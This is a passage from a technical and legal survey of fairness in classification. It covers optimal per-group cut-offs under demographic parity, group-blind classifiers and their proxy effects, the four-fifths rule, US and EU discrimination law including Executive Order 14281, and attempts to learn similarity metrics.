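Only t remains to be found. At t = 0 both cut-offs are 1/2, and t stays at zero if the unadjusted classifier already meets the tolerance. Otherwise, as t grows, the selection rate in S never falls and the rate in T never rises, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. Fifteen halvings of the interval from 0 to 1 locate t to within about 0.00003. If many people have an η exactly at a cut-off, the rule may have to accept a random fraction of them.

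Both cut-offs move because the first changes in each group lose almost no accuracy. Overturning many refusals in S would mean accepting people with a low η, even though some changes in T would lose less accuracy. The smaller group's cut-off moves further because changing its selection rate by a percentage point affects fewer people. The Census data has about twice as many men as women, so the women's cut-off should move about twice as far. For example, if the women's cut-off moved from 0.5 to 0.40, the men's would move from 0.5 to 0.55.

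*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) contains an earlier version of the rule. Menon and Williamson minimised a weighted combination of error and unfairness and found that, if the classifier sees group membership, the solution is one constant cut-off per group. A user had to tune the weight to get a particular gap, whereas Zeng and colleagues show how to compute t for a chosen gap. Menon and Williamson also expressed the increase in error caused by the fairness requirement as a sum over the people whose answers change, each counting in proportion to the distance between their η and the original cut-off.

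A learner can also reach the optimal rule through weighted training, without post-processing. Suppose it accepts people whose estimated probability of a positive label is above 1/2. To make it apply a cut-off of c to a group, weight that group's positive labels by 1 − c and its negative labels by c. For a cut-off of 0.444, each positive label counts 1.25 times as much as a negative one. Zeng and colleagues apply these weights by resampling the data before training or by weighting errors during training. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing uses different weights, which may not give the optimal cut-offs.

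Zeng and colleagues ran all three versions of their method 50 times on the Census data. When they allowed a gap of 8 points, the average gap was 7.5 points with resampling, 7.9 with weighted errors and 8.2 with post-processing.

### Four ways to close the same gap

This example compares the optimal rule with simpler methods. Groups S and T have 5,000 members each. Members' chances of a positive label are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 in S and between 0 and 1 in T. A cut-off of 0.5 selects 37.5% of S and 50% of T, so the parity gap is 12.5 points. The label error is 26.9%.

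Since the groups are equally large, the optimal rule moves both cut-offs by the same distance, t. The selection rate becomes 0.5 − t in T and (0.3 + t)/0.8 in S. These rates are equal when t = 0.1/1.8, or about 0.056.

| Method | Cut-off in S | Cut-off in T | Selection rate in both groups | Added label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal rule | 0.444 | 0.556 | 44.4% | 0.35 points |
| Lower the cut-off in S only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.63 points |
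| Raise the cut-off in T only | 0.5 | 0.625 | 37.5% | 0.78 points |
| Random relabelling | 0.5, then accept a random fifth of those refused | 0.5 | 50% | 3.1 points |

Each method changes the answers of 625 people, so the methods differ in accuracy only because they change different people's answers. SDB lowers only the cut-off in S, which promotes people whose chances lie between 0.4 and 0.5 and adds an average of 0.1 errors per promotion. Random relabelling promotes people with an average chance of 0.25 and adds an average of 0.5 errors per promotion. The optimal rule adds an average of 0.056 errors per change.

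Compared with the unadjusted classifier, the optimal rule accepts 347 more members of S and 278 fewer members of T. A decision-maker who is unwilling to take the favourable outcome away from anyone can instead lower the cut-off in S only. This adds only 0.28 more points of error here, but it also selects 625 more people in total.

The accuracy lost also depends on how many people are near the cut-off. Suppose the initial selection rates were the same, but only half as many members of S had chances just below 0.5. Reaching parity by lowering the cut-off in S alone would then require a cut-off of 0.3 instead of 0.4, and the added error would double to 1.25 points. This helps explain why parity lowers accuracy by several points on the Census data, where the average promotion by SDB added about half an error.

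Better prediction can therefore increase the error that parity adds. If new attributes revealed everyone's label in the example, nobody would be near the cut-off any more. The base rates are 50% in T and 40% in S, so parity would raise the error from zero to 5%, whereas the optimal rule under parity originally added only 0.35 points. The total error would still be far below the original 27.2%. Extra information can't raise the lowest error possible under parity, because a classifier need not use it.

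### The cost of the last few points

Exact parity is often unnecessary, and a small tolerance can save much of the cost. In the example, if we allow a gap of ε, the optimal rule adds an error of

(2/9) × (0.125 − ε)²

Closing the first half of the gap raises the error by 0.09 points, and closing the second half raises it by another 0.26. The second half adds more because the changes start with people whose predicted probabilities are near 1/2 and then move to people whose probabilities are further from it.

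The curve that gives the lowest possible error for each allowed gap is convex, so closing each further point of the gap adds at least as much error as closing the one before. Menon and Williamson proved this, and Zeng and colleagues proved it for a wider class of fairness measures. The curve is convex because we can toss a coin to decide which of two classifiers to use. This gives the average of their errors and a parity gap no larger than the average of their gaps, so the curve can't rise above the straight line between any two of its points. The argument doesn't work for the ratio of selection rates, because the combined classifier's ratio isn't generally the average of the two ratios, and Menon and Williamson warn that their proof doesn't cover that measure.

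If a person's attributes determine their label with certainty, the trade-off curve is a straight line, because each changed prediction adds one full error. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with people spaced evenly along a line from −1 to 1. Those to the right of 0 have a positive label, and those to the right of a second point belong to the group. The further apart the two points are, the less the label and the group overlap, and the fairer a classifier can be without losing accuracy.

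Zhao and Gordon's bound also loosens when some parity gap remains. The two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference in base rates minus that gap. With a five-point gap on the Census data, the minimum total falls from 19.45 to 14.45 points.

Zeng and colleagues calculated the curve for simulated data whose true probabilities they knew. The best possible accuracy was 75.3% with an allowed gap of 30 points, 74.6% with 20, 73.6% with 10, and 72.7% when no gap was allowed. Rounding can explain why the last drop is slightly smaller than the one before, which would be impossible on a convex curve. Logistic regression with post-processing, trained on 10,000 records, matched these figures except at exact parity, where its accuracy was 72.2%.

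For the Census data, nobody knows the true curve. The companion paper reports results for FairBayes-DDP+, a method that estimates the optimal cut-offs, averaged over 1,000 repetitions:

| Allowed gap | Measured gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 13.5 points | 80.8% |
| 10 points | 9.6 points | 80.5% |
| 6 points | 5.4 points | 80.0% |
| 2 points | 1.3 points | 79.4% |
| 0 | 0.8 points | 79.1% |

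Tightening the tolerance from 14 points to zero lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The step from 14 to 10 lowered it by 0.3 points, and the step from 6 to 2 by 0.6. However, the method's error was 19.2% even at the loosest tolerance, compared with about 15% for the standard learners without adjustment. A more accurate predictor might lose more than 1.7 points, for the reason above.

### The price of learning from limited data

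The optimal rule uses the true probabilities, but a learner must estimate both the probabilities and t from n records. In the companion paper, Zeng and colleagues ask how close any method can come to the optimal rule in the worst case.

Label error alone is a poor measure of closeness, because a classifier that exceeds the allowed gap can have fewer errors than the best classifier that respects it. They therefore add a charge for the excess:

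excess risk = (error − error of the optimal rule) + t × (gap − allowed gap)

Here t is the optimal rule's own price for closing the gap, so a classifier can't gain by ignoring the constraint. When the constraint matters and the selection rates change smoothly with the cut-offs, the worst-case excess risk of any method is at least a constant times

n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ))

Here d is the number of attributes, β measures how smoothly people's chances vary with their attributes, and γ describes how thinly people are spread near the cut-offs. The share of people within a small distance z of a cut-off is roughly proportional to z^γ. In the example with 5,000 people in each group, γ is 1.

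The first term comes from estimating the probabilities, which ordinary classification also requires. The second comes from locating the cut-offs, which only parity requires. With four attributes and β = γ = 1, the terms are n^(−1/3) and n^(−1). A thousand times as much data would shrink the first term by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 1,000. Finding the cut-offs therefore adds almost nothing to the difficulty of learning in this case.

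The second term dominates when γ exceeds 1 + d/(2β), meaning that very few people are near the cut-offs. This makes ordinary classification easier because there are few close calls, but it makes the cut-offs hard to locate because moving them hardly changes the selection rates. A small sampling error in the rates then causes a large error in the cut-offs.

As printed, the theorem's conditions can't hold when γ is above 1. They require the share of people near a cut-off to be at least of order z^(1/γ) and at most of order z^γ, but for small z the lower limit is then larger than the upper one. The published rate fits a lower limit of order z^γ, so the exponent 1/γ is probably a misprint.

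FairBayes-DDP+ reaches the best possible rate, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But it isn't always the most accurate choice for a particular dataset, as its results on the Census data show.

### Several outcomes, privacy and later adjustment

When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, one cut-off per group is no longer enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derived the optimal rule for this case in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*. If the classifier is given each person's group, the rule adds a bonus or penalty that depends on the group to each outcome's probability, then picks the outcome with the highest total.

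Suppose a lender estimates that the right outcome for an applicant from S is a cheap loan with probability 0.36, a standard loan with probability 0.40 and no loan with probability 0.24. Without adjustment, she gets the standard loan. If parity requires a bonus of 0.06 for cheap loans in S, the cheap loan's total becomes 0.42 and she gets that instead. With only two outcomes, the bonuses are equivalent to a separate cut-off for each group.

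The right bonuses are hard to compute from a finite sample, so Zhang and colleagues also study a smoothed rule that picks an outcome at random, giving outcomes with higher totals a higher probability. With the amount of smoothing set to 0.05, the applicant would get the cheap loan with probability 59%, the standard loan with 39% and no loan with 2%. Smoothing makes the bonuses easier to compute but loses some accuracy whenever the rule picks an outcome with a lower total.

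A lender may also have to protect the privacy of the people in its data. Differential privacy requires that replacing one person's record barely changes the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs, and algorithms usually achieve this by adding random noise. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) combines differential privacy with parity for several outcomes. Its post-processing method, DP2DP, starts with a private classifier trained on labelled records. It then estimates the groups' shares and the adjustments for parity from N other records, adding noise at both steps. The parity gap doesn't depend on labels, so these records need none, and an organisation with many unlabelled records can use them to estimate the adjustments more precisely.

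Say and colleagues prove that DP2DP approaches its target for the parity gap at a rate of log(N)/√N, compared with 1/√N for the best methods without privacy. They describe the two rates as essentially the same, which is reasonable for very large samples. With 10,000 records, though, the extra factor of log(N) is about 9, and the result doesn't specify the constants. The rate also applies only to the parity gap, not to label error, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost to the noise.

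A third line of work concerns changing the tolerance after training. Separate cut-offs already allow this. Methods that enforce parity during training can sometimes achieve a better trade-off, but they must be retrained for every new tolerance. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) try to combine the better trade-off with a tolerance that can be changed without retraining in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*.

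Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB) is based on a theorem about how much accuracy a looser parity tolerance gains. Loosening the tolerance moves each cut-off back towards 1/2 and changes the answers only of people between the old cut-off and the new one. Each of these people adds |2η − 1| to the gain in accuracy, where η is their chance of a positive label. A small relaxation therefore gains most when many people are close to the cut-offs for exact parity. GFB trains a neural network to re-encode people so that more of them are close to those cut-offs, while still predicting labels well. After training, it uses the same search for cut-offs as before.

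Re-encoding can't add information about anyone's label, so GFB can't beat the optimal rule for the original attributes. It can help only a learner whose estimates are imperfect. Moving people towards the strict cut-offs could also lower accuracy at exact parity.

Sakata and Fukuchi tested GFB on the Census data, criminal records and two sets of face photographs, one of which was CelebA. They summarised each method's trade-off curve by its hypervolume, the area of accuracy and fairness combinations that the curve improves on, so a larger value is better. On CelebA, GFB scored 0.820 and ordinary post-processing with separate cut-offs scored 0.726, a difference several times larger than the variation between runs. FairBiNN, which must be retrained for every tolerance, did better than GFB on the other set of photographs and on the criminal records.

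On the Census data, GFB scored 0.801 and separate cut-offs scored 0.785. With only five runs and standard deviations of about 0.04, this difference could easily be due to chance. The scores are also hypervolumes, so a user can't work out from them how many points of accuracy GFB would preserve at the gap they are willing to tolerate.

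## Must the classifier know who belongs to which group?

SDB and the optimal rule both apply a different cut-off to each group, so they require each applicant's group when a decision is made. A lender may not have this information, and the law may forbid using it. The alternative is a group-blind classifier, which uses only the other attributes.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting sex from the data doesn't produce parity, because other attributes are related to sex. The "relationship" attribute in the Census file includes the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal the sex of about 45% of the people in the file. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) trained a classifier on the Census data without the sex column. It still selected 25% of men and only 8% of women.

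A group-blind classifier must treat a man and a woman alike if their other attributes are the same. If those attributes had the same distribution among men and women, every group-blind classifier would satisfy parity. Lipton and colleagues are mistaken in writing that only accepting everyone or nobody would then satisfy it. A group-blind classifier can accept men and women at different rates only because the other attributes carry information about sex, and a group-blind method has to use the same information to close the gap.

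### Using membership only in training

Many methods use group membership in training but not afterwards. For example, the training records may include each person's sex, but the finished classifier takes only the other attributes. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. They tested one by Zafar and colleagues, which limits the correlation between sex and the classifier's score. If men have more work experience, the method can lower the correlation by giving less weight to experience or more weight to an attribute that is more common among women.

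Developers of hiring software often use a cruder procedure, which Raghavan and Kim (2024) describe in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. The developers build a model and compare its selection rates across groups. If the rates differ significantly, they remove attributes that contribute to the difference and rebuild the model. They repeat this until the difference is no longer significant.

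Lipton and colleagues prove that no group-blind classifier can be more accurate than separate cut-offs with the same selection rates, because separate cut-offs select the people in each group with the highest chances of a positive label.

The two approaches coincide if the other attributes fully reveal sex. A flexible enough classifier can then infer each person's sex and apply separate cut-offs without taking sex as an input. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a classifier should be as legally suspect as one that does take sex as an input. More often, the attributes only partly reveal sex, and a group-blind method can then harm members of the group it is supposed to help.

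### Hiring by hair length

Lipton and colleagues show this with simulated records of 2,000 job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience. Men had 11 years of it on average and women had 5, so employers had hired men at a much higher rate. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. (The printed formulas give the longer hair to the group with more experience, but this contradicts the text and is probably a slip.)

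With Zafar and colleagues' method, women's hiring rate rose to 105% of men's, but the classifier did this by rewarding long hair. It refused several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience would not have been enough. Under the formula for the simulated labels, an applicant with 12 years of experience had a 99% chance of a job under the old practice and one with 9 years had a 5% chance, so the refused women were among the strongest applicants.

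Lipton and colleagues concede that few employers would knowingly use hair length, but any attribute related to sex can have the same effect. This creates a bad incentive, because a developer can improve the results of a group-blind method by adding attributes that predict sex, even if they have nothing to do with the job.

### Tests on real records

For a more realistic test, Lipton and colleagues used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Faculty had approved men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the approved women as rejected. The other attributes contained little information about sex. Given a random man and a random woman, a model trained to predict sex from those attributes could tell which was which 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

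In the half of the data kept for testing, Zafar and colleagues' method refused 43 applicants who would otherwise have been accepted. Five of them were women, whose attributes resembled those of male applicants. Many of the people it newly accepted were men whose attributes resembled those of women. Five is a small number among about 4,500 applicants, but these women were refused because of an attempt to correct the bias against women.

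The method also did little to equalise the rates. It raised women's selection rate from 71.4% of men's to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table gives the ratio of the two groups' selection rates, so 100% means parity.

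| Data and protected attribute | No adjustment | Zafar and colleagues' method | Separate cut-offs with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing, marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default, sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departures, marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer departures, marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

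Separate cut-offs came closer to parity on every dataset except the bank data, where both methods essentially reached it. The credit card result is less impressive than it looks, because the group-blind method had lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and the cut-offs were allowed to lose as much. On the Census data, the group-blind method made the ratio slightly worse. It limits a correlation rather than the parity gap itself, so a better group-blind method might do much better. Raghavan and Kim mention more recent evidence that training-only methods may lose little accuracy.

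### The most accurate group-blind rule

These experiments don't tell us whether the harm came from a poor method or from blindness itself. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) answered this in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* by deriving the most accurate group-blind classifier under exact parity. The notation is the same as for the optimal rule, except that η(x) is now the chance of a positive label given only the attributes x that the classifier sees. Let q_S(x) and q_T(x) be the probabilities that a person with these attributes belongs to S and to T. For two groups, the rule accepts the person when

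η(x) ≥ 1/2 + (t/2) × [ q_T(x)/p_T − q_S(x)/p_S ]

where t is the number that makes the selection rates equal. If the attributes reveal membership with certainty, this gives the two cut-offs of the optimal rule for known membership. If they say nothing about a person's membership, the bracket is zero and the cut-off is 1/2. Between these extremes, the more a person resembles a typical member of S, the lower the cut-off.

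The best group-blind classifier therefore depends on an estimate of the attribute it isn't allowed to take as input. Gaucher and colleagues point out that the simpler approach of guessing each person's group and applying that group's cut-off generally fails to produce parity.

*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) extends the result to numerical predictions, such as salaries. The best group-blind prediction under parity depends on two numbers, the unadjusted prediction and the difference in the bracket above. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) builds on this result and also describes the optimal prediction as implicitly inferring the protected attribute.

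Divol and Gaucher also prove that group-blind predictions can't reach parity without reordering people within groups. They assume that the unadjusted predictions violate parity and that nobody's attributes reveal their group with certainty. Suppose the adjusted predictions kept everyone in the same order within each group. Under parity, each adjusted prediction has the same rank among men as among women. Since the order hasn't changed, the same must be true of each unadjusted prediction. The unadjusted predictions would then already have satisfied parity, which contradicts the first assumption.

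For yes-or-no decisions, the best group-blind rule can avoid this problem if it only adds acceptances or only removes them. Otherwise, some people lose an acceptance while lower-ranked members of their own group gain one. The rule may also refuse an applicant when the employer is lenient but accept the same applicant when the employer becomes stricter.

### Two equally qualified women

In the earlier example with 5,000 people in each group, let S be women and T be men. Suppose a test reveals each applicant's chance of doing the job well, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 among women and between 0 and 1 among men. Suppose 80% of men and 20% of women mention football in their applications, and football has no bearing on the job.

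Among applicants who mention football and have chances of up to 0.8, there are 1,250 women for every 4,000 men, so the probability of being a woman is 24%. Among those who don't mention it, there are 5,000 women for every 1,000 men, so the probability is 83%. Because the groups are equally large, the optimal cut-off is 1/2 + t × (1 − 2q), where q is the probability of being a woman. The selection rates are equal when t is about 0.152, which gives a cut-off of 0.58 for people who mention football and 0.40 for people who don't.

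If two women each have a 0.5 chance of doing the job well, the classifier accepts the one who doesn't mention football and rejects the one who does. It also rejects a woman with a 0.57 chance who mentions football, though she would have got the job without the correction for parity. A man with a 0.41 chance who doesn't mention football gets the job because of the correction.

| Applicants | Cut-off | Newly accepted | Newly refused |
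|---|---|---|---|
| Women who don't mention football | 0.40 | 507 | 0 |
| Women who mention football | 0.58 | 0 | 100 |
| Men who don't mention football | 0.40 | 101 | 0 |
| Men who mention football | 0.58 | 0 | 319 |

The rule selects 45.7% of each group. It changes 1,027 decisions and adds 0.95 percentage points of label error, compared with 625 decisions and 0.35 points for the optimal rule when group membership is known.

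Removing football from the applications would make the best group-blind rule less accurate. The test result would then be the only clue to sex, and only men have chances above 0.8. The rule would accept people with chances between 0.45 and 0.80, refuse those between 0.80 and 0.91, and accept those above 0.91, which would add 4.3 points of error. An attribute that is irrelevant to the job can therefore make a group-blind classifier more accurate under parity, and Lipton and colleagues warned about this incentive to use such attributes.

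### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Blindness to group membership reduces accuracy and can harm the people it is meant to protect, so the main reason to accept it is legal. United States law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. One, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids it in employment, making it illegal to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (*Unlawful employment practices*, 2008).

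Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The doctrine comes from Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971, available from Justia), in which a power company required a diploma and passing test scores. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose and allowed the requirements, but the Supreme Court struck them down because they disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no demonstrated connection with job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

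A disparate impact case has three steps, as Raghavan and Kim explain:

1. The plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

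An employer with unequal selection rates has to justify them, and can keep them if the justification is good. Very few plaintiffs win at the third step. The law therefore doesn't require parity, but employers have a strong incentive to stay close to it to avoid the cost of a defence.

An employer can be guilty of disparate treatment even with a blind classifier, if they deliberately use a proxy to disadvantage a group. Lipton and colleagues make this point with the example of literacy tests for voters. They therefore keep the legal terms separate from the technical question of whether a classifier takes group membership as an input.

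### What the four-fifths rule is

The four-fifths rule, the 80% rule mentioned earlier, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies would generally regard a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. An employer whose test had no adverse impact did not have to prove that the test was valid, and proving it could be expensive.

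The agencies called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb for choosing which practices to investigate. According to Raghavan and Kim, courts have generally refused to treat it as the legal test. A ratio below four-fifths doesn't always establish a case, and an employer with a higher ratio can still be liable. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that researchers in responsible AI have treated the rule as if it were the whole doctrine.

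One weakness of the rule is that it doesn't account for sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The larger firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the smaller has 10. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for disadvantaging men. Courts therefore also ask whether a difference could have arisen by chance. Even at the larger firm, a standard test shows that a difference this big would arise about one time in ten if men and women were equally likely to be hired.

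The rule is also harder on selective employers. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails it, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes. Yet for every 200 Black applicants, matching the white rate would mean one more hire at the first employer and 34 more at the second.

Researchers and software vendors nevertheless use the rule as a design target and look for the most accurate classifier whose ratio is at least four-fifths. Raghavan and Kim warn that this can help a firm avoid lawsuits without making its decisions fairer. For example, a firm can choose a cut-off at which the selection rates happen to match, even though its scores strongly favour one group. The disparity returns if a manager later picks from the top of the list.

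### The ban on separate cut-offs in hiring

In the 1980s, state employment offices in the United States often reported applicants' scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within their own racial group, a practice called race norming. Two people with the same percentile looked equally good to an employer, even if their raw scores differed. Race norming compares people by what Xu and Strohmer call relative similarity.

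Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, US employers selecting people for jobs or promotions may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban makes no exception for employers who want to correct past discrimination.

If a classifier's confidence score counts as the result of such a test, the ban covers both the optimal rule for known membership and SDB, even though SDB leaves the men's cut-off unchanged. Random relabelling would also be unlawful, because it alters women's results on the basis of sex. A hiring firm in the United States therefore cannot safely use the method that loses the least accuracy under parity.

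The same problem arises outside employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or race, so a lower cut-off for women applying for ordinary loans would also be disparate treatment. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so a university could not defend separate cut-offs by race as a way to reach parity.

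The law is less clear on methods that use group membership only in training. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had committed disparate treatment by throwing out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. But the Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. Lipton and colleagues think that training-only methods fit this idea of fair test design. Raghavan and Kim report that some scholars agree that these methods could avoid the legal problem, but that the methods are not yet widely used.

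### Executive Order 14281 and its aftermath

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order set a federal policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing the relevant laws, including Title VII, and to review their pending cases and existing court settlements. It also revoked presidential approval of parts of the Justice Department's regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money, and asked the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides similar state laws.

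The order describes disparate-impact liability as a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever outcomes differ. That description is hard to reconcile with the three-step procedure, under which employers who can justify their practices generally avoid liability. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, argues in its analysis *Trump's Executive Order* that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law.

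Agencies followed the order. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however, and workers can still sue under Title VII themselves. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let a case go forward as a collective action against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. The plaintiffs claim that the software had a disparate impact on applicants over 40. States can also enforce their own laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

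The order does not change the ban on disparate treatment. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services that members of a majority group need no stronger evidence of discrimination than anyone else. A man who lost a job because of a higher cut-off for men could rely on that ruling. Employers now face less federal pressure to reach parity, but using separate cut-offs for each group, the most accurate way to reach it, is as legally risky as before.

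### The European Union

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. The employer can justify the criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. As in the United States, a parity gap calls for a justification but isn't unlawful in itself.

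Separate cut-offs would be direct discrimination unless they qualified as positive action, which EU law allows within limits. In Marschall (1997), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men, provided the employer considered each candidate individually. In Abrahamsson (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified women ahead of better-qualified men. SDB also accepts women with lower scores than some of the men it refuses. An employer might reply that the scores are biased and the women are equally qualified, but it would need evidence beyond the parity gap.

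Leaving sex out of the inputs is not a complete defence in Europe either. In Dekker (1990), the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. A classifier that relied on an equally revealing attribute could also be challenged as directly discriminatory. Football, in the example above, is a much weaker proxy for sex, so using it would more naturally raise a question of indirect discrimination.

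To measure or correct a parity gap, a developer needs to know the group membership of at least some people. EU data protection law generally forbids processing data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. Data about sex and age are not restricted in this way. The AI Act of 2024 adds an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring. Article 10(5) lets these providers process restricted data to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. They must limit access to the restricted data and delete it after correcting the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which the Act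 had scheduled for August 2026.

This exception suits methods that use group membership only in training. A system with a separate cut-off for each ethnic group would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it was in use, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data. Permission to process the data also doesn't override the ban on direct discrimination, so a provider could lawfully use ethnicity to train a group-blind classifier and still break the law by giving each ethnic group its own cut-off.

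## Could the missing similarity metric be learned instead?

A learner without a metric has to rank people by a score that may be biased and assume parity to decide how the two groups compare. A good metric would make both unnecessary, so researchers have tried to obtain one from human judgements or from data.

### Building outwards from one group

Dwork and colleagues suggested building the metric in two stages. Machine learning first supplies the distances within T, the people outside the protected group S. Experts who know both groups then match each member of S to a counterpart in T, and the member of S gets the counterpart's distances. If the experts match a woman who ran a family business with a man who managed a shop, her distance from every other man is the same as his.

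The second stage needs people because bias distorts comparisons between groups more than comparisons within them. In the earlier example, a model gives each woman 90% of her fair score. Two women with fair scores of 0.60 and 0.50 get 0.54 and 0.45, so they appear 0.09 apart instead of 0.10. A man and a woman who both have fair scores of 0.60 get 0.60 and 0.54, so they appear 0.06 apart instead of zero, and the data contain no sign of the mistake.

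Dwork and colleagues also considered asking a panel of experts for the distances between selected pairs of people. They left open how many pairs the panel must judge before one can estimate every distance to within a constant factor.

### Is a metric easier to learn than a fair classifier?

Learning the metric may be no easier than learning a fair classifier directly. If we knew the right counterpart in T for every member of S, we could build a fair classifier for S by taking any classifier we trusted on T and giving each member of S their counterpart's chance of a positive label. Conversely, if we knew everyone's fair chance of a positive label, we could use the difference between two people's chances as the distance between them. A metric also requires far more numbers than a classifier, because it needs a distance for every pair of people instead of one score per person.

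The objection is weaker if the metric only has to be approximate. Underestimating the distance between two people doesn't harm fairness, because it makes the Lipschitz condition stricter. One metric can also serve many lenders with different aims, and a panel can judge similarity without knowing who repaid a loan. Still, comparing people across groups is as hard for the panel as for the classifier.

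### Fairness on average over many comparisons

In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) allow the learner only a limited number of queries to the metric. Each query draws a random pair of people and returns their distance, possibly with noise that averages to zero. The metric can be any symmetric function, so the sampled distances imply nothing about a pair outside the sample. That pair might be at distance zero, and the Lipschitz condition would then require equal treatment for the two people. A learner that sees only a sample can therefore guarantee the condition for every pair only by treating everyone alike.

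Kim and colleagues relax the condition to metric multifairness. They call any set of pairs a comparison. For example, one comparison might pair every woman who has a degree with every man who has one. A classifier gives each person x a score f(x) between −1 and 1, and it is metric multifair for a collection C of comparisons if, for every comparison in C,

average of |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ average of d(x, y) + τ

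where both averages run over the pairs in the comparison and τ is a small tolerance. If every single pair were a comparison, this would be the Lipschitz condition with some slack. To make learning from a sample possible, each comparison must instead contain at least a share γ of the pairs from which the queries are drawn.

The strength of the protection depends on C. Suppose C contains only the comparison of all of S with all of T, and T has better credit on average. The average distance between the two groups is then large, so a classifier could favour everyone in T over everyone in S, including the well-qualified members of S. Kim and colleagues therefore want C to include every comparison defined by a simple rule, such as a short decision tree or a combination of a few attributes.

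Their algorithm trains a linear classifier in small steps. At each step, it checks whether any comparison in C clearly exceeds its limit. If one does, it adjusts the weights to reduce that violation; otherwise, it adjusts them to predict a labelled example better. The final classifier uses the average of the weights from the steps at which no comparison clearly exceeded its limit. Each violation is a convex function of the weights, so averaging can't create a large one.

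Apart from smaller logarithmic factors, the number of metric queries is of the order of

log(|C|/δ) / (γτ²)

where |C| is the number of comparisons and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Adding comparisons is cheap, but protecting small groups is not. For example, 100 yes-or-no attributes define 200 groups by one attribute each, and 40,000 comparisons between those groups. Combinations of three attributes define about 1.3 million groups and 1.7 trillion comparisons. With δ = 0.01, the logarithm only about doubles. But if the attributes are independent and evenly split, a comparison between three-attribute groups covers 1/64 of all pairs instead of 1/4, which multiplies the number of queries by another 16.

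Kim and colleagues prove that the number of random queries must grow with the logarithm of |C|, since an algorithm that uses fewer can only make nearly useless predictions. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the algorithm has to search C for a violation at every step. The search is fast if an efficient learner exists for the rules that define C. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method works for every C.

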